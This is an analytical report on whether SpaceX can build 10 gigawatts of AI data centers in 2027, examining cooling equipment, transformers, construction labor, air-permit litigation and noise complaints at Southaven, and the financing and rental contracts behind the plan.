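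The plant could process up to 13 million gallons a day, enough to remove about 1.4 gigawatts of heat by evaporation. Bontigui and Patel suggested it could make Colossus 2 a "net zero" user of water. But the city utility says Colossus 2 will not draw from the plant, so any benefit would have to come from replacing the drinking water that Colossus 1 and other industrial users now consume. The delay matters for the aquifer but doesn't hold up SpaceX's data centers, which can use city water in the meantime.

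### Cooling equipment at Colossus 2

Satellite images are the best public record of SpaceX's cooling equipment, because most of it stands outdoors. The 119 air-cooled chillers that Ontiveros and colleagues counted in August 2025 could remove about 200 megawatts of heat, or 1.7 megawatts each. In January 2026, Bontigui and Patel counted about 130 dry coolers and 135 adiabatic coolers for 400 megawatts, or 1.5 megawatts each. The two counts may include some of the same machines under different names, since chillers and dry coolers both look like boxes with fans on top when seen from above. Chillers use much more electricity than dry coolers.

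By mid-June, Epoch AI estimated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of computing and enough power for about 900. Its GPU servers needed at least 830 megawatts. These estimates are too rough to show whether cooling or power was scarcer, but they do not show the large surplus of both that Musk described in August as SpaceX's goal.

Between August 2025 and June 2026, cooling capacity at Colossus 2 grew by about 66 megawatts a month. To cool 10 gigawatts of data centers built in 2027, SpaceX would have to add capacity about 13 times as fast. At 1.5 to 1.7 megawatts per cooling machine, that would take roughly 6,000 to 6,600 machines, or 16 to 18 a day. Musk's target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling would take about twice as many.

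SpaceX has not disclosed how much cooling equipment it has ordered for 2027. On the October 20 call, Musk said that the company might deploy power, cooling and supporting infrastructure faster than everyone else combined, according to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. Hours later, *SpaceX pushes AI scaling into industrial realm* (Yu, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, described power equipment as becoming the limiting factor and the AI race as a contest to turn electrical capacity, cooling systems and hardware into usable computing. That agrees with Musk's remarks, but may simply reflect them.

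### Transformers and switchgear

A power line at high voltage carries the same power with less current, so it loses less energy. Transformers lower the voltage in stages as the electricity approaches the racks. Wherever the supply divides, switchgear (cabinets of switches and circuit breakers) can cut off a faulty circuit before it damages the rest.

The largest transformers have the longest waits. In mid-2025, the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that raise the voltage at power plants. With those waits, SpaceX would have had to order between March and July 2025 to receive them by the end of 2027, but suppliers were still discussing its 2027 order in June 2026. Switchgear and large chillers usually arrive sooner, but waits of about a year are common when many developers are buying, which would still be too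 long for much of the plan.

Transformer factories can't expand production quickly. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, and its maker usually designs it for one particular connection. Skilled workers wind the copper coils partly by hand around a core of special steel that few mills produce. The maker then must dry the insulation and test the finished transformer at high voltage.

SpaceX can avoid some of the longest waits for equipment by generating electricity nearby. Ontiveros and colleagues saw medium-voltage lines between the Southaven plant and Colossus 2. Over that short distance, electricity can travel at close to the voltage the generators produce, without very large transformers at both ends. The data halls still need many smaller transformers, which are more standardized and easier to buy. If each handled 3 megawatts, supplying 12 gigawatts would take about 4,000 of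 them.

The 500-kilovolt connection to TVA is evidence that SpaceX can also get large transformers. It opened about three months after the utility's board approved it, so SpaceX must have ordered the equipment well before the approval or found a faster source. Ten gigawatts of new sites would be harder to supply this way, because the company would need scarce equipment for several sites at once.

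Other AI companies are looking for electrical equipment too. SemiAnalysis tracks 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter of 2026. All those power plants will need switchgear, and many will need transformers. As with turbines, SpaceX can outbid most buyers for a place in the queue, but that does not increase the total supply.

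### Electricians and pipefitters

AI data centers need unusually many electricians and pipefitters because of their dense wiring and liquid cooling. Pipefitters join the pipes, test them under pressure and flush out debris that could block a cooling plate. Electricians connect and test every circuit before the GPUs can start. Much of this work comes near the end of construction, when delays leave finished halls and expensive GPUs idle.

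SpaceX's application for the Starbase project estimated 5,550 construction workers, and the first phases may provide about 0.6 gigawatts of computing. If SpaceX built at Minihard's pace, it would need 5.4 gigawatts under construction at any moment, which would take roughly 50,000 workers at the Starbase ratio. The number could be much lower if the 5,550 workers are not all on site at once, or if they would also build later phases.

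The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians and 500,000 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, so finding 50,000 construction workers of all trades is possible. But most electricians and pipefitters already have jobs, often far from SpaceX's sites, and an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. SpaceX would also compete for pipefitters with a large gas export terminal under construction at the Port of Brownsville, near the planned Starbase data centers.

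SpaceX can reduce the work on site by having factories assemble pumps, pipes and electrical cabinets into large modules and test them in advance. Crews then only have to connect the modules. This helps most when every building has the same design, but SpaceX's recent sites include two converted warehouses, a four-story building and single-story ones.

### Does rocket engineering make this easy?

On the August call, Musk called data centers on the ground "a trivial problem" compared with large reusable rockets. He likened SpaceX to the New York Yankees playing a little league team.

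SpaceX's engineers have useful experience with pumps, valves, welded pipes and heat exchangers, which they work with under far harsher conditions than those in a data center. The company's satellite business may be even more useful, because it makes thousands of similar machines. SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink broadband satellites in operation at the end of June. A company with that experience can simplify a cooling module, make some parts itself and fix faults quickly, and SpaceX's speed in Memphis suggests that these abilities help.

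A data center is hard to build in a year mostly because it takes so much equipment and labor. SpaceX's rocket engineers can't avoid the wait for transformers unless the company designs around the part or learns to make it, and they can't replace thousands of electricians. SpaceX also has a limited number of people to manage its projects. It put off the wastewater plant, which is technically far simpler than a rocket, to concentrate on Colossus 2, and in 2027 it would have many more projects at once.

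Musk's most specific engineering proposal is to use the Starmind satellites' rack on the ground too, as a "radical simplification" of Nvidia's. The rack is harder to cool in orbit, where there is no air to carry heat away and a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. SemiAnalysis calls it an error to treat the cold of space as free cooling. A flat panel radiating from both sides at 60 degrees Celsius gives off at most about 1.25 kilowatts per square meter, so a rack that draws 135 kilowatts would need a panel of more than 100 square meters.

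At 80 degrees, the panel could be about a fifth smaller. SpaceX therefore has a strong reason to design the satellite's computer for hot coolant. The same design would let dry coolers on the ground work in hotter weather without chillers or mist. Because a satellite has no technicians to replace parts, its rack can omit some of the connectors and access space that Nvidia's needs. That could make repairs harder on the ground, and if one failed part means removing a whole rack, SpaceX could lose some of what it saved on construction.

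The new rack will probably do little to help SpaceX meet the 2027 target. SpaceX plans to launch the first satellites that year, and it would have to test the ground version and produce it in large numbers before using it in many buildings. A simpler rack could save weeks of plumbing and wiring, but the same GPUs would produce just as much heat and still need transformers.

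## Air permits, noise and local opposition

A large gas power plant usually needs an air permit before it can run. SpaceX started its plant in Southaven, Mississippi, without one, relying on an exemption for mobile equipment. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the turbines did not qualify. The ruling matters for the 2027 target because truck-mounted turbines are the quickest way to power a new site, and SpaceX plans to move its turbines between sites.

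### What the Clean Air Act requires

The Clean Air Act is the main US law on air pollution. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, describes how it works in a court brief for the NAACP, the civil rights organization suing over the Southaven plant. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for pollution in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them, which must be at least as strict as the federal template. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it, including in suits brought by private citizens.

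A new gas turbine plant generally counts as a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Regulators calculate emissions as if every turbine ran at full output all year, unless a permit sets a lower limit. The owner of a major source must get a permit before construction and install the best available pollution controls. On a turbine, that usually means a catalyst that turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A smaller plant needs only a simpler state permit.

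Cars, trucks and portable engines come under different rules, which apply mainly to their manufacturers. A generator that a contractor tows between building sites falls under these rules if it stays at each site for less than 12 months. xAI argued that its turbines did too, because they sat on trailers and would leave within a year. The NAACP's lawyers reply that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is as long as two semi-trailers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the case, *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

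### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI first used the exemption at Colossus 1 in Memphis, where the Shelby County Health Department issues air permits. The county let the turbines run without a permit from 2024 because they were supposed to stay less than a year. In July 2025 it granted a permit for 15 of them. The NAACP and another group appealed, but the county's air pollution board voted 6-1 on December 15 to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous timeline of the dispute. By then the argument had moved across the state line.

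The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* records that the state's environmental regulator wrote to xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech about the Southaven turbines on July 29, 2025. The regulator considered the turbines mobile and temporary, so they would not need permits. xAI began running them in August.

Less than six months later, on January 15, 2026, the EPA took a different view and completed a rule for new turbines that closed what the timeline calls the "nonroad engine" loophole. Turbines were still running at Southaven nearly two weeks later, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, which includes thermal drone footage of them. xAI says it relied on the state's advice, a defense that is stronger for 2025 than for the months after the EPA's rule.

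The company did apply for a permit for the permanent plant meant to replace the trailers. More than 200 residents came to a hearing on February 17, and none spoke in favor, according to a protest letter by the NAACP (2026). The state's permit board unanimously approved the plant's 41 turbines on March 10. In a press release that day, the NAACP (2026) objected that the board had met on an election day, nearly three hours from Southaven.

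### The NAACP's lawsuit

On April 14, the NAACP (2026) filed a complaint accusing xAI and MZX Tech of installing and running 27 trailer-mounted turbines without an air permit between August and December 2025. On May 6, it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continues (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down*, 2026). SpaceX had added six more by then, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. It had 69 turbines by July.

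On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the case in order to end it. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* that in July the department added that the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, supported the request. The EPA was therefore backing the dismissal of a lawsuit whose main argument matched the agency's own January rule. The positions don't strictly conflict, because the government is arguing about who may enforce the law and has not argued that the turbines complied with it.

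Mississippi then negotiated its own order with SpaceX, announcing on July 30 that the company would start removing the temporary turbines on August 18 and finish by July 2027. Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reports that some may run up to five months past their original deadline. If that deadline was the 12-month limit, those turbines could stay for about 17 months, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for equipment that stays less than 12. Environmental groups objected that the order allowed another year of illegal pollution, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*.

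On October 19, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the federal government could join the lawsuit but could not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later, the government asked her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection, according to a court filing reported in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On October 30, Brown refused SpaceX's request to dismiss the case. Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) reports that she found the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that position did not bind the court, and the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted.

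In its October 30 ruling, the court did not decide whether SpaceX had broken the law or whether the turbines had to stop. It does not appear to have ruled on the injunction by December 5.

The government may do better on appeal to the Fifth Circuit. In a dissent in a case against ExxonMobil, several of that court's judges worried that private lawsuits like this one take over a power that belongs to the president, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*.

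### What the turbines emit

Earthjustice estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the threshold for a major source. The turbines could also emit up to 180 tons of fine particles, 500 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The nearest homes are half a mile away, and an elementary school is about a mile away.

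These figures come from the plaintiffs' lawyers and describe what the plant could emit, so actual emissions are probably lower. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives much higher alleged figures of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. Most of the difference is probably due to the plant's growth. Scaling the earlier formaldehyde figure from 495 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts gives 46 tons, close to the newer figure.

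Pollution controls make a large difference. The county permit for Colossus 1 allowed 15 turbines, with about 247 megawatts of capacity, to emit 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year:

Colossus 1, with the permit's limit: 87 tons ÷ 247 MW ≈ 0.35 tons per MW

Southaven, 27 temporary turbines: 1,700 tons ÷ 495 MW ≈ 3.4 tons per MW

The 12 gigawatts of supply that SpaceX needs for 10 gigawatts of new computing could emit about 41,000 tons a year at the Southaven rate, or about 4,200 tons at the Colossus 1 rate. The permit dispute matters to the neighbors largely because it could determine whether SpaceX has to install the catalysts.

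### Effects on health

Fine particles and smog raise the risk of asthma, heart disease and other illnesses. The turbines' effect on people around Memphis is far less certain, and the evidence so far concerns air quality rather than illness.

A University of Tennessee study linked the earlier turbines to more air pollution in greater Memphis, according to Particle News' *Mississippi Regulators Approve xAI's 41-Turbine Gas Plant for Southaven Data Hubs*. Southwest Memphis also has an oil refinery, a TVA gas plant and heavy truck traffic, so it is hard to tell how much of any increase came from xAI. In June 2025, tests that the city of Memphis paid for found no dangerous levels of pollution near Colossus 1, but the contractor sampled on only two days and did not measure ozone, the main component of smog.

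SpaceX denies that the Southaven turbines have harmed air quality. In an October brief quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), the company cites monitoring data and modeling by experts, and points out that the area officially meets the federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. An official at the state regulator said that the permanent plant would not expose nearby residents to unhealthy levels, Particle News reported.

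The official designation is good evidence that the region's air has not become dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the air on a street half a mile from the turbines, because regulators use a small number of monitors to represent a large area. The designation also does not settle the legal question, because the strictest permit rules for new plants, called "Prevention of Significant Deterioration," apply specifically where the air still meets the standards, to keep it that way.

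### The noise lawsuit and the offer to buy homes

Residents of Southaven filed a separate lawsuit over the plant's noise in June 2026. It is a proposed class action, in which a few residents sue on behalf of about 10,000, according to Constantin (2026) in *Musk's xAI and SpaceX hit with data-centre noise lawsuit*. They say the plant has lowered their home values and quality of life. In CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*, neighbors describe migraines and ringing ears, and the mayor advises them to "consider selling." Eggers (2026) reported in *Residents file lawsuit challenging noise pollution from Elon Musk's data center* that the noise never stops.

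This is testimony rather than measurement, but basic acoustics makes it plausible. Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and 69 equal turbines are about 18 decibels louder than one. If no hills, trees or walls block the sound, 69 turbines half a mile away would be as loud as one about 320 feet away. Removing half of them would lower the noise by only 3 decibels, which people barely notice. So the gradual removal SpaceX agreed with the state will bring the neighbors little relief until most of the turbines are gone, and the permanent turbines will make noise too.

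SpaceX has asked the court to throw out several of the claims, which it says rest on "flawed legal theories," according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceX buying out 418 homes near flagship AI data center* says the company is offering to buy a whole neighborhood, but only from owners who drop out of the noise lawsuit. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who mention "hundreds" of homes, say SpaceX also wants to house construction workers in them.

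Both purposes make business sense. If the homes cost $300,000 each, all 418 would cost about $125 million, or three days' income from one gigawatt of computing at $15 a watt per year. With four workers in each, they would house nearly 1,700 people, which would help at one site, but the whole plan might need roughly 50,000 workers. The purchases probably wouldn't end the lawsuit, because at two or three people per home, about 1,000 residents would leave, a tenth of the proposed class.

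The offer gives residents who want to leave a buyer for a house that may be hard to sell, but they have to give up their claim for the harm already done. Those who stay would still hear the turbines and would have construction workers as neighbors.

### The case for the project

Supporters stress the size of the investment. SuperTalk's *SpaceXAI removing temporary turbines from Southaven data center* puts the data center project in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, at $20 billion. Construction creates work for local trades, and buildings full of GPUs can bring in a lot of property tax unless officials waive it. Southaven also got $40 million in the Gun Range land swap. According to the government's October filing, Mississippi has told the court that a shutdown would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption" to the state's economy.

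Most of these benefits come during construction, since a finished data center employs few people relative to its cost. Some of the benefits also go to places other than those bearing the harms. Southaven gets the exhaust and noise from a power plant that mostly supplies data centers in Memphis.

The federal government argues on national security grounds that the military relies on Grok, citing a Pentagon declaration that Grok helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. SpaceX told the appeals court that if the judge stopped the turbines, Grok "would effectively cease to function" and the company would lose billions of dollars. Some of the Southaven capacity runs Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so an interruption would also affect SpaceX's paying customers.

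### What a court could stop in 2027

An injunction would now do less damage than SpaceX predicted. When the company gave its warning on October 12, it had already removed nearly a dozen of the 69 temporary turbines. The rest generate about 1 gigawatt, and Musk says the new TVA connection can supply almost as much. If the judge stopped the turbines today, SpaceX could probably keep Grok running, but it would have less power for the GPUs it is installing at Gun Range and Spam. About 0.8 gigawatts of computing would have to wait for the permanent turbines. Nameplate compute would not fall, because it counts installed GPUs.

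Fines alone are unlikely to change SpaceX's plans. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as one violation for a full year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, roughly what a gigawatt of computing earns in a month. Judges often impose much less than the maximum, and the judge in this case might reduce the fine somewhat because SpaceX followed the state's advice.

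The bigger risk is to SpaceX's next sites, where it could reuse the turbines leaving Southaven. Brown's ruling interprets Mississippi's plan, so it does not bind courts in other states. But opponents there can still cite it, and the EPA's January rule applies nationwide. If SpaceX has to get a permit before it switches on trailer-mounted turbines at each new site, it loses some of the speed that justifies their high fuel cost.

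How long a permit takes depends on the state. The Clean Air Act gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major source. If regulators took the full year and installing the turbines took another month, SpaceX would have had to apply by the end of November 2026 to have them running by the end of 2027. Texas approved the 35 turbines for Starbase on November 16, ten weeks after the application. At that pace, SpaceX could apply as late as September 2027.

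Federal rules also apply to sites in Texas, but the state offers standard permits, with conditions written in advance, for power plants that keep their emissions below the major-source threshold. Good catalysts can bring emissions close to the threshold even at a plant of several hundred megawatts, and SpaceX can divide its capacity among separate sites. Fuel cells should be easier to permit because they emit very little nitrogen oxide. An ordinary Texas permit can take much longer if residents obtain a formal hearing.

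SpaceX would need ten to twelve approvals the size of the Starbase one to cover the 7.6 to 9.2 gigawatts of supply it still lacks. Regulators in different places can work on them at the same time, so in a state that issues permits as quickly as Texas, turbines will probably take longer to get than permits.

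## What the plan costs and who would pay for it

SemiAnalysis estimates that a new AI data center costs $50 billion per gigawatt, including the GPUs. At that price, adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 would cost about $500 billion. SpaceX had $14.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it would need to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars. It would also need customers who keep paying several times the usual rent for a GPU.

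### The bill and the spending so far

In August, Johnsen told investors to expect capital spending to stay at about the second-quarter level in both the third and fourth quarters, according to SpaceX's transcript. He was right about the third quarter, but SpaceX expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, about twice as much. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* gives the upper figure.

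| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Capital spending, second quarter of 2026 | 18.4 (15.8 for AI) |
| Capital spending, third quarter | 19.6 |
| Capital spending, fourth quarter, expected | 35 to 40 |
| Average quarter in 2027, for 10 GW at $50 billion each | 125 |
| Cash and securities on June 30, 2026 | 100 |

The cash SpaceX had in June would pay for less than a quarter of the plan, and the company has other uses for it. Besides spending $55 billion to $60 billion on capital projects in the second half of 2026, SpaceX has agreed to buy radio licenses for a reported $8 billion.

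Analysts expected SpaceX to spend about $70 billion in 2026 and $197 billion in 2028, Gerut reported in October. The 2026 forecast was too low, since SpaceX should spend at least $73 billion in the last three quarters alone. The 2028 forecast is less than half of what the plan would cost in 2027. Either analysts doubt that SpaceX will build 10 gigawatts, or they expect it to lease much of the equipment, which may not count as capital spending.

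An early draft of the prospectus gave a far lower cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. That is $2.7 billion per gigawatt, which can't include the GPUs. The article says SpaceX could recover its spending in under a month. The two clusters have 430 megawatts, so at that price they cost $1.16 billion, slightly less than one month's rent under Anthropic's original contract.

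The deleted figure of $2.7 billion per gigawatt is still useful as an estimate of what SpaceX pays for everything except the computing equipment. If equipment makes up three quarters of SemiAnalysis's $50 billion per gigawatt, as Cape Fear Advisors' figures for Nscale suggest, it costs about $37.5 billion, which brings the total to about $40 billion. In the second quarter, SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI while its nameplate compute grew by 0.4 gigawatts, which also works out to about $40 billion per gigawatt. Both estimates are rough, because SpaceX may pay for equipment months before installing it, and a converted warehouse with rented turbines is cheaper than a new site. A reasonable range for 10 gigawatts is $400 billion to $500 billion.

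### The rental contracts

In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, the contract's maximum was $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) and found that the exit terms had also changed.

| Customer | Price | Term | Cancellation |
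|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms in June | $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs | To May 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side after the first three months |
| Anthropic, terms in October | About $3.1 billion a month from December | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Google | About $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs | – | 90 days' notice |
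| Not named, signed in July or early August | $6.7 billion in total | Six months from October 2026 | – |

The agreement in the last row is worth $13.4 billion a year, so it is presumably the contract that other accounts put at $13.3 billion. The customer may be Anthropic again. According to 杨's Chinese news article *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元*, reports in late September valued Anthropic's agreements at up to $84.5 billion. That is about $40 billion more than in May, and three years at the new contract's $1.1 billion a month would also total about $40 billion.

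Reflection AI, a startup that develops AI models anyone can download, also rents from SpaceX. Its payments must have been fairly small in the third quarter, because only two customers supplied more than a tenth of SpaceX's revenue. One was reportedly Anthropic, and the other was probably the US government.

The Google contract gives the clearest price, since it has a fixed number of GPUs. A month has about 730 hours:

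$920,000,000 ÷ (110,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $11.46 per GPU-hour

By the same method, Anthropic's June terms come to $5.27. Anthropic paid less partly because about 230,000 of its 325,000 GPUs were probably the older ones at Colossus 1. It also signed when SpaceX had idle computers.

The difference is smaller per watt, because older GPUs draw less power. Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs would draw about half a gigawatt, which makes its original rent $30 a watt per year. Google's rent is $44 to $50 a watt. Musk's "guess" in August that Vera Rubin would bring in $30 to $50 a watt was close to what SpaceX was already charging. Cape Fear Advisors' figure of $15 a watt is much lower, probably because it is an average over everything SpaceX has installed, including the GPUs it uses itself and those not yet running.

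### What is left for the AI companies

Google's rent is almost four times the $3 per GPU-hour, or $12 billion a year per gigawatt, that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use to estimate how much AI companies earn. They simulated a leading AI model on GB300s, using recordings of real programming sessions, and multiplied its output by OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices to get more than $100 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt. The AI company would keep 88 percent after paying for the computers at $3 per GPU-hour.

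The next table shows the same calculation at SpaceX's prices. The last column shows the result if the AI company's revenue falls by half because it cuts prices or has too few users to keep the GPUs busy.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Rent per GW per year | Margin on $100 billion of revenue | Margin on $50 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $12 billion | 88% | 76% |
| $11.50 (Google) | $46 billion | 54% | 8% |
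| $12.50 (SemiAnalysis's upper price) | $50 billion | 50% | 0% |

Even at Google's rent, an AI company could still make money, but a much smaller shortfall in revenue would put it at a loss. It also has to pay for research, salaries and training new models out of the margin. SemiAnalysis's $100 billion estimate is for GPUs that are busy with well-paid work, and an AI company with a large free service would earn less. The high rent makes most sense for a company that is turning away paying customers and can't get GPUs elsewhere for several months.

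### Does new capacity pay for itself in under a year?

Johnsen said in August that SpaceX's new spending on computing had a "less than one year payback," so he compared it to an ordinary running cost. The next table gives the payback time in months if SpaceX rents out all of a new data center from the first day.

| Annual rent per GW | If a GW costs $40 billion | If a GW costs $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
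| $50 billion | 10 | 12 |
| $46 billion (Google) | 10 | 13 |
| $30 billion (Anthropic, June) | 16 | 20 |
| $12 billion (SemiAnalysis's ordinary price) | 40 | 50 |

Johnsen's claim is plausible for the newest contracts if SpaceX builds more cheaply than SemiAnalysis assumes, but it would not hold at Anthropic's original price. The table leaves out running costs, which are small compared with these rents. Gas for small turbines costs about $340 million a year per gigawatt, less than 1 percent of what Google pays.

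Unrented GPUs delay payback much more. If SpaceX keeps half of a new data center for its own models, the rent from the other half takes twice as long to cover the cost, or about 20 months in the best case. Delays have a similar effect, since SpaceX has to pay for GPUs that don't have power yet. Interest adds a few more weeks.

Payback also depends on customers staying. If a new contract has a three-month minimum and then 90 days' notice, SpaceX can count on about six months' rent. At Google's price, that is $23 billion per gigawatt, roughly half the cost of construction. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported $14.1 billion of contracted cloud sales, although Anthropic's agreement alone was nominally worth nearly $45 billion. Six months of rent from Anthropic and Google at their original prices would be $13 billion, so the company seems to include only sales that customers can't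 cancel.

Musk says the short notice period was SpaceX's idea, and it has worked well so far. When prices rise, SpaceX can end a cheap contract, or threaten to end it in order to negotiate a better one. The same clause benefits customers when prices fall.

In late May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX why it had not filed the Anthropic contracts publicly. The company replied that it could easily rent the capacity to others if Anthropic left. That was very likely true during the shortage, but customers have the most reason to leave when they can find cheaper GPUs elsewhere. SpaceX would then have empty data centers just as rents were falling. If rent fell from Google's price to $12 billion after six months, SpaceX would need another 17 to 27 months to recover the rest of its money.

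### One customer pays a third of the revenue

In its third-quarter report, SpaceX disclosed that a customer it called "Customer B" had supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Customer B had paid about $1.68 billion a month, which is consistent with Bloomberg's identification because it falls between Anthropic's original rate and the rate that starts in December.

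That is about $5 billion for the quarter, or two thirds of the AI business's revenue. The share of total revenue was 19.5 percent in the second quarter and has risen since, and December's higher rent will probably push it up again.

If Anthropic gave notice as early as the October terms allow, one of its agreements with SpaceX would end in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. SpaceX would lose $37 billion a year of income while it is supposed to be building fastest. Anthropic also has agreements with smaller GPU-rental firms, including Nscale and Lambda. It probably won't leave that early, since it recently more than doubled the amount it rents, but it could use its right to leave to ask for a lower price.

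Companies generally have to file contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX told the SEC that the 90-day exit in its contract with Anthropic showed that its business did not depend on Anthropic. That argument is less convincing now that Anthropic accounts for a third of SpaceX's revenue.

### What lenders have agreed to

SpaceX's stock listing and the bonds it sold in June together raised about $111 billion, roughly a quarter of what the plan would cost. On average, the bonds pay 5.855 percent interest and run for 11.7 years.

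SpaceX turned to Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, to finance its 2027 GPUs. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, described SpaceX as stuck between mature technology companies such as Google and startups such as OpenAI. On October 25, Musk announced that SpaceX had closed the financing and called it "primarily callable debt," meaning SpaceX could repay it early, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 billion in debt for GPUs* (2026). SpaceX had a commitment at that point, and it signed the lease on December 1.

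Headlines have since reported one financing at different stages as $40 billion, $44 billion and $51.3 billion. On November 20, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes, more than first planned because of investor demand, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026). The $51.3 billion in the final lease includes SpaceX's own contribution.

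The lease works like a loan for a car, according to the terms in Second Order by TKN (2026), in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*:

1. SpaceX pays 15 percent of the price before the lender buys each batch, or up to $7.7 billion in all.
2. An entity that Apollo manages buys the GPUs and leases them to SpaceX.
3. Each quarter, SpaceX repays one nineteenth of the remaining $43.6 billion, plus interest at about 8.28 percent a year.
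4. After just under five years, SpaceX can buy the GPUs for a token sum.

Once every batch is running, SpaceX would pay about $3.2 billion a quarter at first, and less as the debt shrinks. Interest would total about $9 billion over the lease. SpaceX can leave early, but it would have to repay what it still owes and compensate the lender, so the debt is less flexible than Musk implied by calling it "callable". The 15 percent payment was not part of the October commitment, so Apollo got better protection even though investors were eager.

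The interest rate gives some idea of how lenders see the risk. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares it with the rates on other recent loans for AI equipment. SpaceX's rate is much closer to the 7 percent charged on a loan that relied on a contract with Meta than to the 12.3 to 16.9 percent paid by Fermi, a company still trying to build its first data center campus.

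The lease may pay for the 440,000 Vera Rubin GPUs that Musk wants running by the end of June 2027. SpaceX expects deliveries in the first half of that year. At $37.5 billion per gigawatt, $51.3 billion would buy equipment for about 1.4 gigawatts, which is what those GPUs would draw and about a seventh of the planned 10 gigawatts.

SpaceX would need more than seven leases of this size to finance all the equipment:

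| Part of the cost of 10 GW | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Equipment, lenders' 85 percent | 319 |
| Equipment, SpaceX's 15 percent | 56 |
| Buildings, power and cooling | 27 to 125 |
| **SpaceX's own share** | **83 to 181** |

The lower figure for buildings, power and cooling uses the cost from the deleted disclosure, and the higher one uses SemiAnalysis's total.

SpaceX could conceivably raise its own share from cash, more bonds and rent. If it added the 10 gigawatts evenly during 2027, its new capacity would average 5 gigawatts over the year. Renting out half of that would bring in $75 billion to $125 billion at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, but only $30 billion at $12 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX would therefore rely partly on high rents to pay for the later buildings, and a late start would reduce that income.

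Under this plan, SpaceX would have to borrow nearly $350 billion in 2027 alone. Analysts don't expect its total debt to reach $350 billion until 2029.

### Nvidia and Microsoft

SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to lend SpaceX part of the money by letting it pay for GPUs later. It suggests that this is why Musk promised in August to buy only from Nvidia, after his companies considered chips from Google and AMD. That is a reasonable guess, since Nvidia has very high profit margins and can afford to wait for some of its money.

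There is some circumstantial evidence that Nvidia could provide credit. Cape Fear Advisors found that four of the six named partners in Nvidia's $500 billion platform for financing AI equipment also belong to the group behind the Apollo lease. But the filings don't show whether the platform is connected to the lease. For now, credit from Nvidia is a possibility and should not count as money SpaceX has raised.

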